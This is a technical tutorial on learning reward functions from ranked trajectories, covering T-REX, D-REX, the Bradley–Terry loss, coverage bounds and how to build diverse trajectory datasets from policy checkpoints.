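# Building diverse trajectory datasets for learning rewards from rankings

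## Learning a reward from ranked trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward that scores each step. Writing a reward by hand is hard for many tasks, so researchers also infer one, called a learned reward, from recorded attempts, or trajectories, that a person or an automatic rule has ranked from worse to better. The choice of trajectories matters a great deal, because a ranking carries information only about differences that occur among them.

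### States, actions and returns

In *Half Cheetah*, an environment from the standard test library Gymnasium, the goal is to make a simulated two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and eight joints run to the right as fast as possible. At every time step, the simulator outputs 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion, which form the state, $s$. The controller then sets six torques, each between −1 and 1, which form the action, $a$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

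Run a policy for a while and the result is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. A rollout is the same thing with the stress on which policy produced it, and a segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory. The simulator attaches a reward to each step, positive for distance covered forwards and negative for moving backwards. There is a second, smaller term. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah*, a variant that reports the parts of the reward separately, recovers the standard reward by giving weight 1.0 to running forward and 0.1 to a control cost, in effect a charge for heavy torques. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

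$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum, which is usual when comparing short stretches of behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise its expected return.

In a benchmark like this one, the experimenter knows the true reward, which expresses what people want from the robot, but hides it from the learner and uses it afterwards to check what the learner got right. Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward in a usable form. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but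 isn't what people want.

### Why a demonstration is not enough

When no reward is available, a robot can learn from a person's demonstrations of the task. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state–action pair as a supervised training example and fits the policy parameters that maximise $\prod_{(s,a)} \pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of the recorded actions given their states. Training needs neither a reward nor trial and error. But small mistakes carry the robot into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes bigger mistakes. Even a policy that copied the demonstrator perfectly would perform only as well as the demonstrator.

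Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose behind a demonstrator's actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A policy trained on that reward might then cope with states that the demonstrator never showed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off different aims. They showed that their algorithm's policy is guaranteed to perform close to the expert's level, even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's reward.

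That guarantee is useful when the demonstrator is skilled. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that this is rarely the case in robotics, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints, and people have cognitive limits. For example, someone steering the half-cheetah by joystick might manage 2 metres per second when the body could do 5 (both numbers are invented). This is a poor demonstration under the true reward, which increases with speed. A method that searches for rewards under which the demonstration looks near-optimal will therefore reject the true reward, and may choose something like "one point for every step at 2 metres per second". A policy trained on that reward will run at 2 metres per second, and more optimisation won't make it faster, because the learned reward is already highest at that speed.

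*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which looks for a reward that explains a ranking over the demonstrations rather than one that justifies the demonstrations themselves, as older methods do. Suppose the dataset holds attempts at 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per second, ranked from worst to best. A reward that increases with speed explains this ranking. It also predicts that 3 metres per second would be better still, even though no demonstration reached that speed.

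Rankings help even when the demonstrator is flawless. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal returns to two other policies of very different quality. The joystick reward above has this defect, since it gives zero reward both for standing still and for moving at a steady 1.9 metres per second. Ranking one of those above the other forces the learned reward to give them different returns. The same paper introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), a method that makes its own ranked data by adding noise to a cloned policy.

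A reward that is zero everywhere gives every policy a return of zero, so every policy is optimal under it and it fits any set of demonstrations. This is the extreme case of a general problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy, which they tried to remove with heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward more simply. If trajectory B ranks above trajectory A, the learned reward must satisfy $\hat J(A) < \hat J(B)$, but the all-zero reward gives both trajectories a return of zero. A strict ranking also rules out any other constant reward, provided that A and B have the same length (otherwise a constant positive reward would rank the longer one higher).

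Many wrong rewards also rank B above A, so a single comparison can't rule them out. The reward ambiguity is the size of the set of rewards consistent with the comparisons so far, and it shrinks only as further comparisons rule out more of them.

### From a ranking to a loss

Fitting a neural network needs something smoother than a list of inequalities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that $\tau_j$ beats $\tau_i$ depend on the gap between their returns under the learned reward:

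$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J(\tau_i) + \exp \hat J(\tau_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(\hat J(\tau_i) - \hat J(\tau_j)\big)}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $\tau_j$ equal the difference in returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who wins. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all preference pairs, that is, over all pairs with a label for which side is better:

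$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)\,:\,\tau_j \succ \tau_i} \log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i).$$

Suppose the network's rewards currently sum to 3 over A and 5 over B, and the ranking puts B higher. The network then gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the ranking had put A higher, the same sums would give a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. Equal sums would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the sums has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the correct label, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the pairs that the network still gets wrong have the most influence on training.

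Each label ranks whole trajectories, but the network scores single steps, and the data doesn't identify which steps made one trajectory better than the other. The network must infer this from many pairs by finding per-step rewards whose sums match the ranking in every pair. The reward it learns therefore depends on which trajectories are selected.

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two trajectories of equal length, because the constant cancels. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned reward to zero mean and a fixed spread before training a policy on it. The scale of the reward is also hard to interpret. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap in returns by a temperature, which sets how decisive a given gap is. And if the network already orders every pair correctly, doubling all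 its rewards lowers the loss further, though the ranking contains no new information. So when the labels come from a consistent rule, a large gap in learned return is weak evidence of a large gap in quality.

The formula is also an assumption about how labels arise. Christiano and colleagues found that it underestimates human error, since people make some mistakes even on easy comparisons, so they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. That would change the 0.88 above to 0.84 and prevent one bad label from producing an enormous loss. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) does not assume that the curve linking returns to preferences is known. It estimates only which of two policies is better, and its experiments use simulated robots. The standard loss is still in ordinary use. For example, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which turns real-time human feedback into preference pairs, trains its reward model on the same softmax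 probability and cross-entropy.

### The pipeline

Put together, the work runs as follows.

1. Produce trajectories of differing quality.
2. Rank them. A person can do it, or a rule. In benchmarks experimenters often sort by true return and pass on only the order.
3. Fit the reward network to pairs from the ranking. This is ordinary binary classification and needs no access to the simulator.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of the true one.
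5. Run the new policy and score it with the true reward.

Sorting by true return in step 2 is less of a cheat than it looks, because the learner still has to infer why some trajectories are better than others, as Brown and colleagues point out in the T-REX paper. But it does make the labels cleaner than a person's would be.

Step 5 tests extrapolation, which has a weak and a strong sense. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues count a policy as going beyond the demonstrator if its expected true return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and as going beyond the best demonstration only if it exceeds the maximum. The average is easy to exceed when the dataset contains many bad attempts.

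### Fixed rankings and live comparisons

Learning from preferences over behaviour goes back to about 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) dealt with swarm robotics, where the expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do, as *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) later explained. In each round of the 2011 method, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program updates an estimate of return, and the robot uses the estimate to build new candidates. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, also from 2011, was a parallel attempt to combine preference learning with reinforcement learning.

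Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks, and most later work builds on their paper. They simultaneously trained a policy on the current learned reward, had a person compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of that policy's behaviour, and refitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons they nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks, and with 900, which took less than an hour of someone's time, they trained a one-legged robot to do backflips. People are more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them. Bewley and colleagues attribute this partly to memory, since scoring needs an absolute scale that drifts over time. However, each comparison provides very little information, a drawback Bıyık stresses.

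T-REX and D-REX start from a fixed dataset that is ranked before the new policy exists, so no one has to supervise training and old recordings can be used. But a fixed dataset lacks a safeguard that live collection provides. When the policy starts behaving in a new way during live collection, a person soon sees clips of the behaviour and can rate it poorly.

Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward only on comparisons gathered at the start, and the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They explained that the states a policy visits shift as it learns, so a reward fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true one. They concluded that human feedback in general has to be interleaved with training. The experiment supports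 a narrower conclusion, because its fixed dataset came entirely from the beginning of training. A fixed dataset that also contained competent play might well have done better, and T-REX in effect relies on that possibility.

With live collection, the program can also choose which comparisons to request as it goes. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) gather trajectory pairs in batches and use optimal experimental design, a statistical technique, to pick the most informative comparisons. Someone building a fixed dataset has to anticipate which comparisons will be informative, and so needs variety from the start.

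### Three meanings of "diverse"

Papers in this area praise diverse data without always separating three properties, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others.

The most obvious kind of diversity is a range of quality. If the half-cheetah runs at between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second in every recording, a model can learn little from the ranking about what distinguishes a good run from a terrible one. The labels also become less reliable, since attempts of similar quality are hard to rank.

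Range of states visited concerns where the robot has been. Recordings from standstill to full speed may all show the same upright gait. The reward network will still output a number for a robot sliding along on its back, but no comparison has constrained that number. In the T-REX paper Brown and colleagues expect data from many areas of the state space to teach both what to do and what not to do. Akrour and colleagues had already built a measure of this kind into their 2011 loop, which favoured new policies that visited different states from the earlier ones. For two policies, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of states that only one or only the other visits, and $c$ the number they share. The diversity is

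$$\Delta = \frac{a + b - c}{\sqrt{a + c}\,\sqrt{b + c}},$$

which gives −1 for identical sets of states and 2 for equally large sets with nothing in common.

Independence between features is the easiest to overlook. A feature here is any measurable property of behaviour, such as distance covered or effort spent. Suppose three runs have distance and effort of 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 3 and 3, ranked in that order from worst to best. They span a range of quality, and perhaps of states, but a reward equal to effort fits the ranking perfectly, and so does one equal to twice the effort minus the distance. Adding a fourth run with distance 3 and effort 1, ranked above the run with distance 3 and effort 3, rules out both rewards, because the two runs differ only in effort and the one with less effort ranks higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, the weight on effort must now be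 negative, so the weight on distance must be positive to fit the ranking of the original three runs.

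## What the dataset has to cover

In the example of distance and effort, the reward was a weighted sum of features, and this simplification makes coverage measurable. The reward of a state $s$ is $w^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the vector of the state's features and $w$ contains one weight for each feature. A trajectory $\tau$ then has feature totals $\Phi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t)$ and a return of $w^\top\Phi(\tau)$. The assumption is weaker than it looks, because the features can be arbitrarily complex. Brown and colleagues' D-REX paper gives the activations of a neural network's penultimate layer as an example.

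### Each comparison is a cut

If trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\tau_j)-\Phi(\tau_i)\big) > 0.$$

With two features, each possible reward is a point $(w_1, w_2)$ in the plane, and the inequality keeps the points on one side of a line through the origin. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. The permitted side is called a half-space. A set of comparisons keeps only the weights that lie in all of its half-spaces, and the reward ambiguity is the volume of that region. Brown and colleagues cap the length of $w$ at 1 because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so the volume would otherwise be infinite. With two features, the ambiguity then depends only on the angle the region spans.

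Suppose the features are distance covered and time spent upright, and the dataset holds three runs, (10, 10), (7, 7) and (4, 4), ranked from best to worst. Their pairwise differences are (3, 3), (3, 3) and (6, 6), so all three comparisons impose the same condition on the weights, $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which leaves half the possible weight directions. The weights (0, 1) meet this condition but reward only time upright. The weights (−0.5, 1) also meet it, giving the three runs returns of 5, 3.5 and 2. But under those weights, a robot that stands still for the whole episode, with totals of (0, 10), gets a return of 10, so a policy trained on this reward would stand still.

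Adding that robot to the dataset and ranking it last narrows the admissible directions to between −45 and 33.7 degrees, about 79 degrees in all, because its comparison with (4, 4) requires $4w_1 > 6w_2$. Its comparisons with the two better runs are weaker conditions, so they rule out no further directions. A thousand extra runs like (5, 5) and (8, 8) would also have ruled out none, because they all differ from the first three by multiples of (1, 1).

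The 79 degrees still include rewards that penalize being upright, such as (1, −0.9), because no run so far covers much distance while lying down. If the true weights are (2, 1), a robot that slides along on its side, with totals of (10, 0), has a true return of 20. Adding this run to the dataset places it between (7, 7), which earns 21, and (4, 4), which earns 12. Ranking (7, 7) above it requires $7w_2 > 3w_1$, which leaves only the directions between 23.2 and 33.7 degrees, including the true one at 26.6 degrees. Two poor runs have cut the angle from 180 degrees to about 10 because each had one feature without the other.

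A strict ranking of 100 trajectories gives 4,950 pairs, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the 99 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. For example, the difference in features between first and third place is the sum of the differences between first and second and between second and third, so comparing first with third doesn't constrain the weights any further.

### How accurate the reward has to be

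Narrowing the set of rewards is only useful if the reward that the learner picks from it leads to a better policy. Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper gives a condition under which this must happen. Let the true reward differ from the learned one by an error $\epsilon(s)$ in each state, and let the absolute values of the learned weights sum to at most 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on the learned one. Then $\hat\pi$ has a higher true return than the average demonstration in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ whenever

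$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best achievable true return and the true return of the demonstrations. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ in the expected total of any single feature.

The second term on the right grows quickly. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low in every state that $\pi^*$ visits and too high in every state that $\hat\pi$ visits, so each step adds up to twice the error to this term. At a discount of 0.99, the steps have a total weight of $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so an error of 0.01 per state makes the term 2 units of return, and an error of 0.1 makes it 20. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.1 removes the guarantee for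 any demonstrator whose return is within 20 of the optimum, a fifth of the possible range.

This bound uses the maximum error over all states, so the condition is very demanding. An error of 1 in a single state raises the bound to 200 units, more than any policy could earn, even if no sensible policy visits that state. The comparisons also don't limit the error in states unlike any in the dataset.

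The bound is more pessimistic than it needs to be in two ways. First, the proof depends on the spread between the highest and lowest error, so it does no harm to add a constant to the reward of every state, which comparisons of equal-length trajectories can't detect. Second, $\epsilon_\Phi$ drops out if reinforcement learning finds the best policy under the learned reward. This term is an upper limit on $w^\top(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})$, the amount by which $\pi^*$ outscores $\hat\pi$ under the learned reward, where $\Phi_\pi$ stands for the expected feature totals of policy $\pi$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under that reward, this amount can't be positive, so only the reward error remains, and it depends on the data.

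Nobody can check the condition on a real task, because both sides contain the true reward, which is unknown. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a method can outperform its demonstrator without meeting it.

### What a full ranking adds

A learned reward can make the expert optimal but misjudge other policies, as Brown and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes. This defect causes problems when the environment changes. In their example, three actions lead to three different end states, and the learned reward is 1 for the state the expert chose and 0 for the other two. If the expert's action later stops leading to the best state, a robot with this reward has no basis for choosing between the other two states, even though one is far worse.

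Proposition 2 compares a full ranking with knowing only the optimal policy. Knowing that $\pi^*$ is optimal gives one half-space for each other policy, $w^\top(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_\pi)\ge 0$. A ranking of every policy gives all of these half-spaces plus those for pairs that don't involve $\pi^*$. Adding half-spaces can only shrink their intersection or leave it unchanged, so a full ranking never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the optimal policy.

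In the two-feature example, suppose (10, 10), (7, 7), (4, 4) and (0, 10) are the only results that any policy can achieve. If we know only that (10, 10) is the best, the weights must satisfy $w_1+w_2>0$ and $w_1>0$, which leaves a 135-degree range of possible directions for the weight vector. Knowing the full ranking narrows that range to 79 degrees.

However, Proposition 2 compares knowing the optimal policy with knowing a ranking of all policies. A real dataset ranks only a few trajectories, and often all of them are mediocre. Ranking only (7, 7) and (4, 4) leaves 180 degrees of possible reward directions, which is worse than the 135 degrees left by knowing the optimum. So the proposition doesn't show that a few ranked poor attempts are more informative than one expert demonstration, since that depends on which attempts are ranked.

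### Are seven comparisons enough?

Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity. By their Corollary 1, removing $x$ per cent of it takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

random half-space constraints. For 99% the formula gives 6.6, so about 7 comparisons would do.

The proof treats the possible rewards as a finite list of hypotheses. A half-space through the origin excludes half of all directions, so the first comparison eliminates about half of the wrong hypotheses. The proof then assumes that every wrong hypothesis conflicts with the same share of the possible comparisons. Under that assumption, each later comparison eliminates half of the survivors, so $1/2^k$ of the hypotheses survive $k$ comparisons.

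The assumption fails for hypotheses that are nearly right. Two weight vectors one degree apart order almost every pair of trajectories the same way, so a random comparison will rarely distinguish them. If a weight vector makes an angle $\alpha$ with the true one, a uniformly random comparison contradicts it with probability $\alpha/180°$. Early comparisons remove the hypotheses that are badly wrong, so a growing share of those left are hard to remove.

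With two features the effect has an exact size. (This is the report's own calculation and isn't in the D-REX paper.) The angle between a random direction and the true one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees. Writing $u$ for that angle divided by 180 degrees, the expected share of directions that survive $k$ independent random comparisons is

$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^k\,du = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

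One comparison leaves half of the possible reward functions, as the corollary predicts, but two leave a third rather than a quarter. Seven leave 12.5%, whereas the corollary predicts 0.8%. Removing 99% takes 99 comparisons.

The corollary's prediction is more accurate in higher dimensions. With three features, 7 comparisons leave 6.3% of the volume, and reaching 1% takes 21. With 100 features, 7 comparisons leave about 0.85%, almost exactly the predicted share, because nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the true one, and a random comparison does exclude about half of those. But with so many features, the remaining volume is a poor measure of how well we know the reward. Seven comparisons supply at most seven difference vectors, so at least 93 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. The weights could move any distance along those 93 directions without violating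 any comparison. A dataset can therefore remove 99% of the volume and still leave most of the trade-offs between features undetermined.

Real comparisons are not random either. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice, and instead inject noise into a cloned policy to produce variety. The three proportional runs above are an extreme case, since their three comparisons give no more information than one. Live collection can do better than chance because each new comparison could, in principle, halve the remaining region of possible rewards.

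### When the labels are noisy

Half-spaces presuppose correct labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model any label can be wrong, so a comparison only makes some rewards less likely than others, and the useful quantity is the distance between the fitted weights $\hat w$ and the true weights $w^*$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded this distance for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Let $x_i$ be the difference in feature totals between the two trajectories in comparison $i$, and collect the differences in a covariance matrix,

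$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

Under some regularity conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat w-w^*)}\;\le\; b, \qquad b = C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons, $C$ a constant and $\kappa$ a factor that depends on how large the gaps in return can be.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted return gaps over the pairs in the dataset, so the bound limits this error on comparisons like those already made. If the trajectories never differ in some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to the left side, however large it is.

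The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared difference between paired trajectories along its eigenvector. The error in the weights is at most $b/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ along that eigenvector and at most $b/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ overall, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Halving the overall bound requires either making four times as many comparisons or using trajectories that differ twice as much along the eigenvector for $\lambda_{\min}$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, more comparisons of the same kind will not reduce the error along that eigenvector.

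For gaps in return of up to $g$, the factor $\kappa$ is $2+e^{g}+e^{-g}$, the inverse of the logistic curve's lowest slope. It is about 9.5 for gaps of up to 2 and about 22,000 for gaps of up to 10. When one trajectory is far better than the other, the label is easy to predict, so it reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later proved a similar bound with $\sqrt\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$, or about 150 in place of 22,000. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that a dataset needs some close comparisons as well as easy ones. The geometry of half-spaces also supports this, since a near-tie between two very different trajectories gives a half-space whose boundary passes close to the true weights.

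The bounds also assume independent comparisons, but the 4,950 pairs from one ranking of 100 trajectories are not independent. Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for rankings of $K$ options split into pairs, where $n$ is the number of rankings, not of pairs.

### Covering one policy or covering everything

A learner doesn't need accurate weights in every direction to find a good policy. It needs to know how the good policy compares with some reference behaviour, such as the average trajectory in the dataset. The relevant quantity is

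$$C(\pi)=\sqrt{(\Phi_\pi-\Phi_{\text{ref}})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\Phi_\pi-\Phi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$ holds the expected feature totals of the reference behaviour. A policy has a high score when it differs from the reference in ways that the compared trajectories seldom differ.

If (7, 7) is the reference and the three proportional runs are the dataset, a policy that reaches (20, 20) scores 3.1. It doubles the best run, but its score stays low because it differs from the reference only in the direction that the comparisons measured. A policy that reaches (20, 5) has an infinite score, which falls to 2.2 once the run that stands still is added to the dataset. So, at least if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, going far beyond the demonstrations is a smaller problem than going in a direction they never varied.

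Zhu and colleagues proved that a finite score for the optimal policy is enough, but only for a pessimistic learner. Such a learner keeps every weight vector consistent with the error bound, scores each policy under the weights that rate it lowest, and picks the policy with the highest score. T-REX and D-REX follow the usual approach of maximising the single best-fitting reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem in which this approach falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average at any sample size $n$ above one, while the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They also simulated the problem 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The fitted weights converged in the sense of the bound above, but the policy based on them did not become good.

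The plain approach fails because maximising the fitted reward favours policies whose reward is overestimated. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the fitted weights, its true shortfall is at most $b\,\sqrt{(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})}$. This bound depends on the features of $\hat\pi$, which are unknown when the dataset is built. So a dataset for T-REX or D-REX has to cover every direction the new policy might take, not just the direction of good behaviour.

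Neural networks need a more general measure. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward be any function $r$ from a chosen class. For two trajectories, write $\Delta_r$ for the gap in return under the true reward minus the gap under $r$. Their coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\}.$$

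$C_r$ is large when some candidate reward agrees with the true reward on the dataset's pairs but gives a very inaccurate estimate of how the target policy compares with the reference. The shortfall of the pessimistic algorithm is proportional to $C_r/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, with further factors for $\kappa$ and for the complexity of the reward class. A richer class contains more rewards that fit the data but are wrong elsewhere, so the same trajectories cover a target less well when the reward model is a large network than when it is a weighted sum of two features.

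### Visiting every state is not enough

A dataset of trajectory comparisons can cover the individual states and actions well and still be inadequate. Zhan and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. In their result, some datasets contain every step of the optimal policy often enough by the usual standard, yet no learner can drive its worst-case shortfall to zero, however many comparisons it gets.

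A dataset can cover every action at every step and still not show which trajectory is best. Suppose a robot chooses action A or action B at each of two steps, and the dataset contains only two trajectories, A then B and B then A, in equal numbers. Each action appears half the time at each step. The two trajectories tie whether A is worth 1 more than B at both steps or 1 less. The best trajectory is A then A in the first case and B then B in the second, but no number of comparisons between the two recorded trajectories will distinguish the cases. Adding one trajectory of A then A and comparing it with either of the others would distinguish them.

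Zhan and colleagues show that if the target policy visits each state–action pair at most $C$ times as often as the dataset does, the ratio for whole trajectories can be as high as $C^H$ over $H$ steps. For example, if the policy that collected the data independently chooses the right action half the time at each of ten steps, an average of one in 1,024 trajectories will be correct throughout. The full ratio matters only if the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory. If each step contributes to the reward separately, independent choices at each step are very good data because they vary the features separately. The problem in the example with A and B was the perfect correlation between the choices at the two steps.

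*LEASE* (2024) argues that a coefficient based on trajectories is hard to combine with the rest of the theory of learning from fixed datasets, and proposes one based on state–action pairs. Such a coefficient may well be easier to use, but if it measures only how often each pair occurs, the lower bound above applies to it, and a low value can't guarantee a good policy without some further assumption.

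### Measuring coverage before anyone ranks anything

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains no labels, so you can compute it from the recorded trajectories before collecting any rankings, and see what is missing while it's still easy to record more. The smallest eigenvalue is the obvious first thing to check. For the running example, with all pairs included, it compares with the remaining angle as follows.

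| Runs in the dataset | Directions left | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), (7, 7), (4, 4) | 180° | 0 |
| The same, plus 1,000 more with equal distance and time upright | 180° | 0 |
| The first three, plus (0, 10) | 79° | 16.4 |
| The first three, plus (0, 10) and (10, 0) | 10° | 22.8 |

The two measures identify the same datasets as hopeless but differ on how much the fifth run helped. The angle depends on where that run ranked, just below (7, 7), which nobody could have known beforehand.

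The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue is at least as useful as the eigenvalue itself, because it shows which runs to record. In the first row it is proportional to (1, −1), which means that the dataset has no runs that trade distance against time upright. The features need a common scale first, which dividing each by its standard deviation can provide. Otherwise, switching from metres to centimetres would multiply the variance of distance by 10,000 and change the ranking of directions, even though the runs are the same.

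The determinant of $\Sigma$ is an alternative. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$, so the determinant is the statistical counterpart of reward ambiguity. It has the same weakness when there are many features, because high variation in most directions can hide very low variation in one. The policy score $C(\pi)$ is better for checking specific concerns. If a designer fears that the robot will learn to slide on its side, a rough estimate of the feature totals for sliding is enough to check whether the dataset contains information about that behavior.

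The same formula can guide which comparison to add next. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for the pair whose feature difference $x$ has the largest $\sqrt{x^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x}$. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose the dataset so far has one comparison, (10, 10) against (4, 4), and $\lambda=1$. Comparing (10, 10) with (7, 7) next would score 0.5, while comparing (4, 4) with the robot that stands still would score 7.1.

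Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a complete procedure called REGIME. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in the poorly covered directions, adds their difference to the matrix, and repeats until it has enough pairs. It runs the policies and asks people for labels only after it has selected all the pairs. Since the selection never uses a reward, the same trajectories can be used to learn several different rewards. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that methods of this kind have to search over all policies for the highest score, which is computationally intractable even in problems small enough to list every state in a table. Scoring pairs from a pool of existing recordings avoids that search, since 100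 recordings have only 4,950 pairs, but it can't find behaviour that the pool lacks.

This limitation is more severe when pairs are picked at random. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses both uniform sampling and a rule that favours pairs with uncertain preferences. Under uniform sampling, the labelled pairs have the same distribution as the recordings, so anything rare in the recordings is also rare in the comparisons.

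*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows in a lemma that if the estimated matrix is within 20% of the true one in every direction, a coverage score computed from it will be within about 12% of the correct score. An approximate simulator may therefore be good enough for planning a dataset.

Choosing the features is harder. The theory of Zhu and colleagues assumes a fixed list and leaves features that change during training as an open question. A neural network learns its features from the same data whose coverage is in doubt. In practice, one could compute $\Sigma$ twice, once for measurements that a person thinks might matter, such as speed, posture and torque, and once for the last-layer activations of a reward network trained on a first version of the dataset. Both can miss relevant features. For example, if every good run also happens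 to be quiet and nobody recorded the motor noise, then quietness is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the ranking but isn't part of what makes the behaviour good. One could not detect this from the eigenvalues of either matrix.

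## Collecting trajectories from policy checkpoints

A reinforcement learning agent usually improves gradually, so a single training run produces bad, middling and good behaviour. To collect trajectories from each stage, an experimenter saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, then runs each copy in the environment and ranks the resulting trajectories.

### Which copies to save

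Checkpoints saved at equal intervals during training are usually not evenly spaced in quality. Suppose an agent's expected return after $k$ updates is $100(1-e^{-k/100})$, which rises steeply and then flattens. Saving every 50th of 500 updates gives ten checkpoints, of which six score above 90 and the worst scores 39. To get checkpoints that score 10, 20, 30, ..., 90, you would need updates 11, 22, 36, 51, 69, 92, 120, 161 and 230. Storage is cheap, so it makes sense to save often, especially early on, and choose which checkpoints to use later.

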